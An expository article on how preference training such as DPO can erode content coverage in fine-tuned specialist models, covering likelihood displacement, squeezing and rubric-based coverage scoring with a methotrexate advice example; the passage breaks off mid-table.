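# Loss of content coverage in fine-tuned specialist models, and how coverage rubrics measure it

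## What content coverage is and how specialist models are trained

A specialist model is a language model that developers have trained further for one field or task, such as clinical notes, counselling or financial filings. Developers often do this training first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, which teach a targeted behaviour such as warmth or caution. Content coverage is the share of the substantive points an answer should include that it actually includes. The second step could improve the targeted behaviour while content coverage falls. A reader might not notice, because the answers would still be true and well phrased.

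Suppose a pharmacist asks a clinical model to draft advice for a patient who is about to start low-dose methotrexate, a tablet for rheumatoid arthritis. One answer reads: "Take the tablets once a week, always on the same day, and never daily. Take the folic acid that your doctor prescribed. Keep your blood-test appointments, because methotrexate can harm the liver and the bone marrow. Use reliable contraception. Call us the same day about a fever, a sore throat or mouth ulcers." A second answer replaces the first sentence with "It is normal to feel uneasy about a new medicine, and you can ring us with questions" and is otherwise identical. Everything in both answers is true, and the second is only three words longer and probably nicer to receive. But it omits the instruction to take the tablets weekly, and a patient who takes the weekly dose every day can die.

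If a panel of pharmacists had listed the required points beforehand, they might have written down five: the weekly schedule, folic acid, blood tests, contraception and the warning signs. The first answer contains all five, so its content coverage is 100%. The second contains four, or 80%. (A plain share treats the weekly schedule and the folic acid as equals, which is one reason why rubrics often weight their points.)

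An answer can be accurate, in that its statements are true, and still leave out much of what it should cover. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) put 1,813 everyday questions about photographs to 14 models. They marked each answer against a checklist of about 15 points, recording whether it met, partly met, missed or contradicted each one. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of contradictions, 2.6% of points, yet it missed 38.6% of them. GPT-4o, a much older model, had the second-lowest rate at 3.4% and missed 54.3%. Ranking the models by contradictions alone would put both ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which contradicted 4.1% of points but missed only 29.2% and had the best overall score. Some of the content was missing because the models had trouble with the photographs. Every model scored higher when the question named the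 object in words, and GPT-4o gained the most. The questions are also very different from specialist work; one asks what dish is in the picture and how to prepare it.

An accuracy score can already include a coverage requirement. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives separate verdicts on whether a response includes the essential facts and whether it contradicts them, and counts the response as accurate only if it passes both.

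Length is a poor measure of coverage, as the methotrexate answers show, though the two are not fully independent. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), a judge scores each news summary separately for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, but the conciseness score drops if the summary is so short that it omits something necessary. Variety also differs from coverage, because it is a property of a set of answers rather than of any single answer. Ten replies to the pharmacist could all include the weekly schedule, or all omit it, whether or not their wording varied.

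### From general model to specialist

Developers begin by training a network with random parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which is generally not yet suited to practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Some developers then continue this pre-training on text from the field. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats continued pre-training as the step that supplies specialist medical knowledge. In finance, *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) continued the pre-training of two open models on Japanese financial text before the next stage.

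That next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. For a question $x$ and an example answer $y$, it raises $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to $y$. This is a sum over the tokens of $y$, so every token counts. If the pharmacists' examples all mention the weekly schedule, fine-tuning directly trains the model to mention it.

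Preference training (or preference optimisation) comes next, and uses judgements of which of two answers is better. *LegalDrill* (2026), a method for training small legal models, begins with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers as a "cold start", then uses preference training on filtered pairs. *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends the same sequence to OpenAI's customers, because a model that already favours the right answers needs smaller changes in the second stage. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) is one exception. As its subtitle states, it adapts base models by reinforcement learning only, so it has no supervised version to use as a baseline.

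The same OpenAI guide demonstrates a preference pair with a customer who asks when a gadget will arrive. The chosen answer is effusive, full of exclamation marks and emoji, and includes a request for an order number or email address. The rejected answer is "Provide your order number for delivery status." The two answers have nearly the same content, so the pair teaches tone. The automated grader in the demonstration then scores replies from 0 to 4, almost entirely for friendliness and enthusiasm. If the tuned model had stopped mentioning the deadline for returns, for example, the score would hardly have changed.

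### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of preference training, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

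- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the loss, the number that training tries to make small.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$; $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$.
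- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts, usually the supervised version.
- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for answer $y$; it is above 1 if training has made the answer more likely and below 1 if less.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
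- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the new model back.

The formula comes out of an older objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward function $r(x,y)$ to people's preferences and then look for the model that maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The best possible model for that objective is

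$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In other words, the ideal outcome is the reference model with its answers reweighted by reward. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption under which the chance that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is the expression inside the DPO loss. Developers therefore never have to fit a separate reward model.

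Before training starts, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the odds between them shift fourfold. With $\beta = 1$, this lowers the loss to about 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$, it lowers the loss to about 0.63, and the odds would have to shift roughly a millionfold to reach 0.22. That is less extreme than it sounds, since the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities. With a low $\beta$, changing the model further can therefore still reduce the loss substantially long after a high $\beta$ would have let the model settle. OpenAI allows values from 0 to 2, suggests starting at about 1, and warns that values near 0 could give unexpected or overly specialised outputs, though its own demonstration uses 0.1.

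The loss depends only on the shift in odds between the chosen and rejected answers. Halving the chosen answer's probability and cutting the rejected answer's to an eighth gives the same value as the doubling and halving above. The reference model restrains the probabilities of whole answers. Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL constraint with keeping a model's outputs varied, which is a claim about variety rather than content coverage. No term in the loss represents a particular point of content, so the loss doesn't specifically protect a short sentence about a weekly dose.

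Developers do not always keep the reference model fixed throughout training. In *LegalDrill*, each new round of DPO uses the current model as its reference, so the restraint limits how far the model moves in each round rather than its total distance from the supervised version.

### The alignment tax and the preference-training tax

An alignment tax is any ability a model loses through training meant to improve its behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the term when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and saw scores fall below GPT-3's on several public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text back into the preference stage. (Usage has since spread. In *Value Alignment Tax*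 (2026) the term refers to side effects among a model's values, when training on one value shifts others.)

GPT-3 was a natural baseline for InstructGPT, but a general model is a bad one for anybody who wants to know what preference training did to a specialist. The quantity needed there is the preference-training tax: the part of a loss that appears between the supervised version and the preference-trained version of the same model. If $S$ is a score on some test, then

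$$S_{\text{general}} - S_{\text{preference}} = (S_{\text{general}} - S_{\text{supervised}}) + (S_{\text{supervised}} - S_{\text{preference}}),$$

and the last bracket is the preference-training tax. When supervised fine-tuning adds more than preference training takes away, the left-hand side is negative and looks like a clean gain. In a specialist model this is the case to expect, since the whole purpose of the supervised stage is to raise scores in the field.

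Ouyang and colleagues report an example in their detailed results. The table below gives their largest models' scores on three reading tests, with worked examples in the prompt. The preference-trained model is the version that had pre-training text mixed into its training, and the last two columns show differences between scores.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | Preference-trained | Change from GPT-3 | Change from supervised |
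|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 45.38 | 48.77 | 46.99 | +1.61 | −1.78 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 33.34 | −1.93 | −2.51 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 69.93 | +0.18 | +4.03 |

On QuAC, which tests conversational questions about a passage, the preference-trained model scores higher than GPT-3 but lower than the supervised model. On SQuADv2, supervised training lowered the score and the preference stage restored it, and comparing only the final model with GPT-3 would have missed both changes. These figures support only limited conclusions, because the gaps on QuAC and DROP are small and the scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, not content coverage. The preference stage also used reinforcement learning rather than DPO, and it started from a supervised model trained with some pre-training text, so the supervised column may not be its exact starting point. The arithmetic still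 shows how the choice of baseline can change the conclusion.

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) define the loss from DPO training as the reference model's average benchmark score minus the DPO-trained model's average on the same benchmarks, so a positive value means performance fell. They consider this loss alongside the gain in alignment, measured by how often the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer in a pair. Their benchmarks test general abilities such as reasoning, code and mathematics. Replacing the benchmark scores with content coverage, and the reference model with the supervised specialist, gives the preference-training tax on content coverage.

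An outsider can compute it only with access to both versions. According to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), few open models come with a saved copy from each stage of training. OLMo is an exception, with base, supervised, DPO and final instruction-tuned versions at two sizes.

### Other meanings of "coverage"

Language model researchers also use the word "coverage" for at least three other quantities, and some of their results could be mistaken for findings about missing content.

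Sampling coverage is the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. If a model tries each of 100 problems ten times and gets 70 of them right at least once, its sampling coverage at ten attempts is 70%. This differs from content coverage, which counts points within one answer.

Prediction-set coverage is a statistical measure used in conformal prediction, where a model returns a set of candidate labels instead of one. A threshold is chosen so that the set contains the true label at a target rate, say 90% of the time, and coverage is the rate it actually achieves. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned models on one task after another and found that coverage fell much faster than accuracy. In the worst case, coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. This doesn't show that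 fine-tuning removes content from answers, because the main experiments used classification and multiple-choice tasks, which have no written answers. On the hardest sequence of tasks, recomputing the threshold for each task cut the coverage loss from 33.1 points to 1.8 without further training, but adjusting a threshold would not restore content missing from a written answer, such as the weekly schedule in the pharmacist's answer.

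The third use concerns training data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask how well the answers in a preference dataset cover the answers a model might come to give. They assume that the dataset's answers come from the reference model, and their strictest condition, global coverage, requires a finite constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every model $\pi$ under consideration,

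$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}},$$

where the maximum runs over all prompts that can occur and all answers to them. If the reference model produces some answer one time in a million and a new model produces it half the time, the ratio is 500,000. They prove that DPO needs this condition to be sure of reaching the best model, while methods that sample fresh answers during training can make do with a weaker one. Without it, a DPO-trained model can drift arbitrarily far from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence, in spite of $\beta$. That bears on how much the reference model really restrains DPO, but the unit in the theorem is the whole answer, and an answer that omits the weekly schedule is simply one more $y$.

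## Why preference training could make a model leave content out

Because the DPO loss protects no particular point of content, whether the weekly methotrexate dose survives preference training depends on the answer pairs, and on where training moves probability. The gradient of the loss shows how the pairs matter. It is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. Rafailov and colleagues derive it as

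$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the log-probability of an answer and $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \rho(y)$ is the reward that the model's own probabilities imply for it. The last bracket sets the direction: make the chosen answer likelier and the rejected one less likely. The $\sigma$ term is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. Doubling the chosen answer's probability and halving the rejected one's brings the weight down to 0.2 if $\beta = 1$, but only to 0.47 if $\beta = 0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

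### What the pairs reward

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so anything the two answers share tends to cancel in the subtraction. A shared opening cancels exactly, but a sentence that appears in both answers after different text cancels only roughly, because the probabilities of its tokens depend on the text before it. The remainder comes mostly from the differences between the answers, including differences that no rater was thinking about.

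Suppose a developer collects 100 preference pairs to teach a warmer tone in advice about methotrexate. In 60 pairs, both answers give the weekly schedule. In 30, only the rejected answer gives it, because the writer of the warmer answer used the space for reassurance. In the other 10, only the chosen answer gives it. The 60 pairs have little effect on whether the model gives the schedule, but 30 pairs train it to leave the schedule out and only 10 train it to include it. In general, a model becomes less likely to include a point when chosen answers omit it more often than rejected ones do. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 100 chosen answers would teach the model to give the schedule about 70% of the time. DPO could lower that rate further, because it trains the model toward whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, including the omission.

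The formula for the best possible model, the reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled, gives a sense of how large the effect might be. The following numbers are invented for illustration. A reference model gives a full answer with all 10 required points 60% of the time and a brief answer with 7 points 40% of the time, so its mean content coverage is 88%. The brief style earns one more unit of reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, the brief answer's share becomes

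$$\frac{0.4\,e^{1/0.5}}{0.4\,e^{1/0.5}+0.6} = \frac{2.96}{3.56} \approx 83\%,$$

and mean coverage falls to about 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one unit of reward means that raters prefer the brief answer in 73% of comparisons, which is a fairly mild preference. A small $\beta$ turns it into something close to a rule:

| $\beta$ | Brief answers after training | Mean content coverage |
|---|---|---|
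| 2 | 52% | 84% |
| 1 | 64% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 75% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 70% |

If reward is unrelated to brevity, training doesn't change coverage. For example, if raters reward only warmth, and full and brief answers are equally likely to be warm, training makes warm answers more common but leaves the split between full and brief answers at 60 to 40 and coverage at 88%.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, which Song and colleagues showed DPO cannot guarantee without very broad data. It also assumes that probability moves only between two kinds of answer, but in a real model it can move to other kinds.

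### Likelihood displacement

The preference-training loss rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls even as the loss falls, so other answers must become more likely. They call the displacement benign if those other answers are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

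Earlier researchers had blamed drops in the preferred answer's probability on limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the supervised stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of those complications by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

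Their explanation starts from how a model scores words. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each token $z$ in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of that embedding with the token's own vector, $W_z$. A DPO step on this pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which changes the score of each token $z$ in proportion to $\langle W_z,\, W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}\rangle$. Similar words have similar vectors, so the subtraction removes much of what "No" and "Never" share. Suppose, for illustration, that the vectors lie on a single axis, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The difference is +0.5, so the score of "Never" changes by −0.75, "No" by −0.5 and "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has gained relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but only "Yes" has risen. The full analysis also counts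 changes to the tokens' own vectors, which favour the chosen token.

For answers of ordinary length, Razin and colleagues derive a score they call CHES, for centred hidden embedding similarity:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\ \sum_{k'} h^l_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^w_k \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $h^w_k$ and $h^l_{k'}$ are the hidden embeddings at successive positions in the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score means a more similar pair and should mean more displacement. They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, and on the UltraFeedback dataset the ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement every time. The lowest-scoring pairs even raised the probability of the chosen answers. Counting how many edits separate the two texts predicted nothing useful.

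In Razin and colleagues' high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one. Pairs that teach brevity by rejecting the fuller of two similar answers may therefore be especially prone to displacement, but the researchers did not count points of content. They tested refusals of unsafe requests. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each request and trained it to prefer refusals. For over 70% of requests, both answers were already refusals, and training cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the rate.

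DPO has often improved general instruction following, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign. They leave open where the probability goes in other settings. Coverage would fall if it went to an answer that gives only four of the five methotrexate points, but not if it went to one that gives all five in other words.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) proposes a more specific account of where the probability goes. A model turns token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the scores, taken to reduce the log-probability of a rejected token $l$, lowers that token's score by $\eta(1-\pi_l)$ and raises every other token's score by $\eta\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is that token's current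 probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase.

If four tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, pushing down the last one with $\eta = 1$ changes them to about 89%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The rejected token could lose at most one percentage point, but the two middle tokens together lost about eight, and the most likely token gained all of the lost probability. The same step against the 80% token would lower it to about 74% and raise all the others. This is why Ren and Sutherland expect the worst squeezing when the model would hardly ever give the rejected answer, which may be the case when another model or a person wrote it.

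They prove that a single training step on a single token lowers the probability of the rejected token and raises that of the most likely other token. They describe their other claims as trends. To look for these trends in language models, they trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked various answers to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely. The rephrasings of the chosen answers fell faster than the chosen answers themselves, which counts against the idea that the probability simply moves to the same content in other words. The log-probability of the greedy choice, the most likely token at each position, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. They computed this with the chosen answer as the preceding text, so it isn't quite the answer the model would write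 unaided. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences (2025)* reports a similar pattern in code, with falling probabilities for the chosen, rejected and variant answers.

Squeezing could raise or lower content coverage. It should make the weekly schedule appear more consistently if the supervised specialist's most likely answer already includes it, and less often if the schedule appears only in some of the less likely answers.

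As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland first ran supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable, and then ran DPO as usual. The other answers they tracked lost probability more slowly than in ordinary training. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers were preferred to the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude, but neither test measured what content the answers included.

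Other researchers are less concerned. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning (2025)*, which studies models that take both images and text, attributes squeezing to unchecked gradients from rejected answers that the model can already easily tell apart from chosen ones, not to a flaw in preference training itself. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning (2025)* separates the push towards chosen answers from the push away from rejected ones. Pushing the model away from rejected answers had no clear effect on where it ended up on material like its training data, and may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

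### Large and small parts of the update

Another explanation concerns changes in the model's weights. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small update to add to each. Singular value decomposition splits each update into directions and ranks them by size. In the main tests, an update had at most 64 directions, and the researchers called the largest 16 the head and the rest the tail.

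They then loaded each part separately into the original model. The tail barely changed its behaviour, while the head produced most of the visible change. When they combined the head from one training run with the tail from another, the combined model behaved like the run that supplied the head. However, a model restricted to the head throughout training did not match a normally trained one, and fell furthest short on tasks unlike the training data.

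Zhang and colleagues suggest that lessons common to many preference pairs collect in the head, while conditional or rarely reinforced behaviour remains scattered in the tail and may be under-represented. A warm tone suits nearly every reply from the pharmacist's model, but a weekly dosing schedule applies to very few drugs, so on this view the schedule would be more likely to be lost than the tone.

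This is still a conjecture. The intervention tests scored final answers to tasks that a program could check, and "coverage" in their paper means breadth of ability. One result also complicates the conjecture. In a run that emphasised multi-step reasoning, loading only the head of the finished update gave better results on unfamiliar tasks than loading all of it, so the tail may matter more while the model is learning than afterwards. All the tests used LoRA, so their results may not apply to training that changes all the weights.

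### Which preference data cause forgetting

Kim and colleagues asked which pairs in a preference dataset do the most harm to a model's general abilities. They considered the reference margin, which is the chosen answer's average log-probability per token under the reference model minus the rejected answer's. They also considered the difference in length. If $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ are the average log-ratios per token between the model in training and the reference model, then the gap that DPO tries to widen splits into

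$$\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l) = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the chosen answer's length minus the rejected one's, and $\bar r$ and $\bar\ell$ are averages over the two answers. When the lengths differ greatly, the $\bar r\,\Delta\ell$ term can dominate and training responds mainly to length.

To test this, they sorted a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness into five equal groups by risk and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group separately. The table shows the average points lost on five general benchmarks (forgetting) and the percentage-point gain in alignment.

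| Risk group | Forgetting (by reference margin) | Gain (by reference margin) | Forgetting (by length difference) | Gain (by length difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 |
| Highest | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 |

Training on the pairs with the most extreme reference margins made the model forget by far the most and learn the least. Margins in favour of the chosen answer were riskier than margins against it, which agrees with the warnings about rejected answers that are already improbable. Vocabulary overlap with general-ability data predicted how much the model learned from a pair but not how much it forgot.

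Kim and colleagues combined the three features into a selection method, BALIGN, which keeps the safest 5% of pairs. In the harmlessness experiment with Llama, general ability fell 5.42 points after training on all the data and 0.93 points after training on BALIGN's selection. It fell only 1.08 points after training on a random 5%, so most of the protection there came from using less data. BALIGN had a clearer advantage in alignment, which improved by 10.82 points, compared with 7.00 for the random sample. With Qwen, BALIGN also preserved general ability better than the random sample did, with a drop of 0.13 points compared with 0.70.

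The forgetting in the table is a loss of general ability, not of content coverage. For Llama, the length score also assigns the same risk whether the chosen or the rejected answer is longer. Which answer is longer should matter a great deal for coverage.

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a small general chat model (1.9 billion parameters) from Bilibili, a Chinese video company. They found that preference training helped most on tasks whose criteria are "discriminative rather than enumerable". For example, people can tell which of two stories is better without being able to list everything a good story needs. The criteria in a coverage rubric can be listed, so content coverage may be among the things that preference training improves least.

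Li and colleagues compared the supervised version with the DPO version on their own test of more than 300 prompts, scored out of 3. Writing rose from 2.469 to 2.593 after DPO, while knowledge fell from 2.218 to 2.123. The drop in knowledge was more than twice the 0.040 rise in open-ended question answering that they count as an improvement, yet they call knowledge "essentially unchanged". They give no margins of error, and with so few prompts per category, the changes in writing and knowledge could each be noise.

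Li and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the chosen answers for unsafe requests. The model began to refuse too often and showed catastrophic forgetting when trained on refusals written by people, but not when trained on refusals that the supervised model had written under instruction. They attribute the difference to how improbable the human text was under the supervised model, though they give no figures for it. If they're right, a clinic that has its staff write warm chosen answers from scratch could run a greater risk than one that asks its supervised model to rewrite its own answers more warmly.

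### Why coverage might hold or rise

Preference training need not reduce coverage. The reference model restrains training, and in the toy case a $\beta$ of 2 keeps coverage at 84%. A pair's weight in the gradient also shrinks once the model has separated its two responses.

Developers can add a supervised term to the loss, giving $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the term's strength. The term directly opposes displacement by rewarding the model for keeping the chosen answer likely. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, it prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering the pairs raised refusals more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) used such a term on financial filings and found that the implied reward of the chosen answers stayed roughly flat, while performance on a task outside the preference data still got much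 worse. The term also reinforces any omission in the chosen answer, such as a missing weekly schedule.

Using preference pairs that favor full answers is probably the better safeguard. If the full style earned the extra unit of reward in the toy case, the share of full answers would rise from 60% to about 92%, and mean coverage from 88% to about 98%. Such pairs are easy to make. Yuan's style pairs match long analytical answers with shortened versions that omit the numbers and dates, and preference training often makes answers longer anyway.

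### What a test could check

The accounts differ in which points should disappear and in what should prevent the loss.

| Account | What it predicts for content coverage |
|---|---|
| Content of the pairs | The points that chosen answers omit more often than rejected ones fall most, and fall further with a lower $\beta$. Pairs that favour fuller answers raise coverage. |
| Likelihood displacement | Coverage falls alongside the probability of the chosen answers, and falls most after training on pairs with high CHES scores. |
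| Squeezing | Points in the supervised model's most likely answer survive. Points that appear only in some of its answers become rarer, especially when the rejected answers were improbable. |
| Head and tail of the update | Points that apply to few prompts fall more than points that apply to many, and restricting training to the head makes this worse. |
| Reference margin and length | With the number of pairs held equal, pairs with extreme margins or very unequal lengths cause larger losses. |
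| Unfamiliar chosen answers | Chosen answers that people wrote cause larger losses than versions with the same content that the supervised model wrote. |

A developer could test the first account against most of the others by editing every preference pair so that both answers contain the same required points and differ only in tone. The answers in each pair would also need to be about equally long, or the model might learn brevity from the lengths alone. If coverage stayed level after training on the edited pairs, the content of the original pairs would be the likely cause of the loss, and better editing would fix it. If coverage still fell, the edited pairs could not have taught the omission directly, and displacement, squeezing or some broader forgetting would be more plausible.

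## How a coverage rubric is built and scored

Any such test has to count how many of the required points an answer contains. A coverage rubric does this in much the same way as the scoring researchers used to compare question-answering systems in the early 2000s.

Ellen Voorhees described that scoring in 2003 for TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations of search technology. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes her definition of an "information nugget" as a fact that an assessor can judge to be either present in a response or absent from it. The assessor listed the nuggets for each question and marked a nugget as vital if a good response had to include it. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes the others as "okay", meaning good to have but not necessary. The assessor then read each system's answer and recorded which nuggets it contained.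 The assessor looked for the same meaning rather than the same wording, so "take it on Mondays and on no other day" would earn credit for the nugget about a weekly schedule.

Assessors may disagree about what is vital, so Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) combined several assessors' ratings into graded weights, according to *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025). In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown weighted the content of summaries without asking anyone to rate its importance. They divided several people's summaries of the same material into units of content and weighted each unit by how many of the writers included it. If four pharmacists each wrote advice on methotrexate, and all four gave the weekly schedule but only one mentioned alcohol, the schedule would weigh four times as much as the point about alcohol.

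### Choosing prompts and listing the points

The prompts should resemble the specialist's real work and should not appear in the preference data. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long research reports, matched the topics of its 50 tasks to 5,842 queries that people had submitted to an in-house research system. A pharmacy could similarly sample its patients' questions, but it would want to include some rarely prescribed drugs, because points that apply to few prompts may be the most likely to be lost.

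Experts then list what each answer must contain. An existing expert answer can be an unreliable substitute for this list because it may leave out facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) study notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. They audited 98 reference notes by clinicians, from two public collections, against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind, so they drew up their lists from the transcripts. To test this procedure, they ran it on consultations whose authors had already written down the facts, and it recovered 646 of 650.

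Experts don't always have to write a rubric from scratch. For *ScholarEval*, Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract 1,076 points, each labelled as major or minor, from published peer reviews of the papers behind 117 research ideas. Six specialists then corrected the results. The supervised model's own answers would be a bad source, because that model would have full coverage by construction and almost any change after preference training would look like a loss. Experts can avoid this by finalizing the list before they see either model's answers.

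### Splitting the list into single checks

In *Rubricon*, a method for generating rubrics automatically, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) ask that each item be clear, test only one requirement, and make sense without the other items or any outside reference. "Explains monitoring and warning signs" would fail because it tests two requirements. If an answer mentioned the blood tests but not the mouth ulcers, the judge (the person or language model that marks the answer) would have to guess whether it met the item.

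Some content can't be split into separate required facts. A good answer about which dishes use a certain ingredient should name several, but no particular dish is required. For GAMUT, their benchmark of questions about photographs, Chen and colleagues first describe a complete answer in a structured form. Each part is a single fact, a list in which every member is required, a list in which only a minimum number is required, an ordered process, or a relationship between things. Fixed rules then turn this description into yes-or-no checks. If seven dishes would be acceptable, the rules might produce one important check for naming at least two of them and seven less important checks, one per dish. An ordered process gets a check for each step and another for the order. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of their questions needed at least one structure other than a single fact.

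A language model researched each question on the web and drafted a rubric, then researched the question again from scratch to find gaps. Ordinary annotators could not improve on the drafts, so a small in-house team revised them, with another round of model refinement in between. In the finished rubrics, 94% of the checks cite a supporting passage from the web.

### Weights and the coverage score

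If item $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $m_k$ is 1 when the answer meets the item and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The coverage score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items. In the table below, the methotrexate list now has eight items, with a total weight of 15.

| Required point | Weight | Supervised model | Preference-trained model |
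|---|---|---|---|
| Take the tablets once a week, never daily | 3 | met | met |
| Call the same day about a fever, sore throat or mouth ulcers | 3 | met | met |
| Keep blood-test appointments | 2 | met | met |
| Use reliable contraception | 2 | met | missed |
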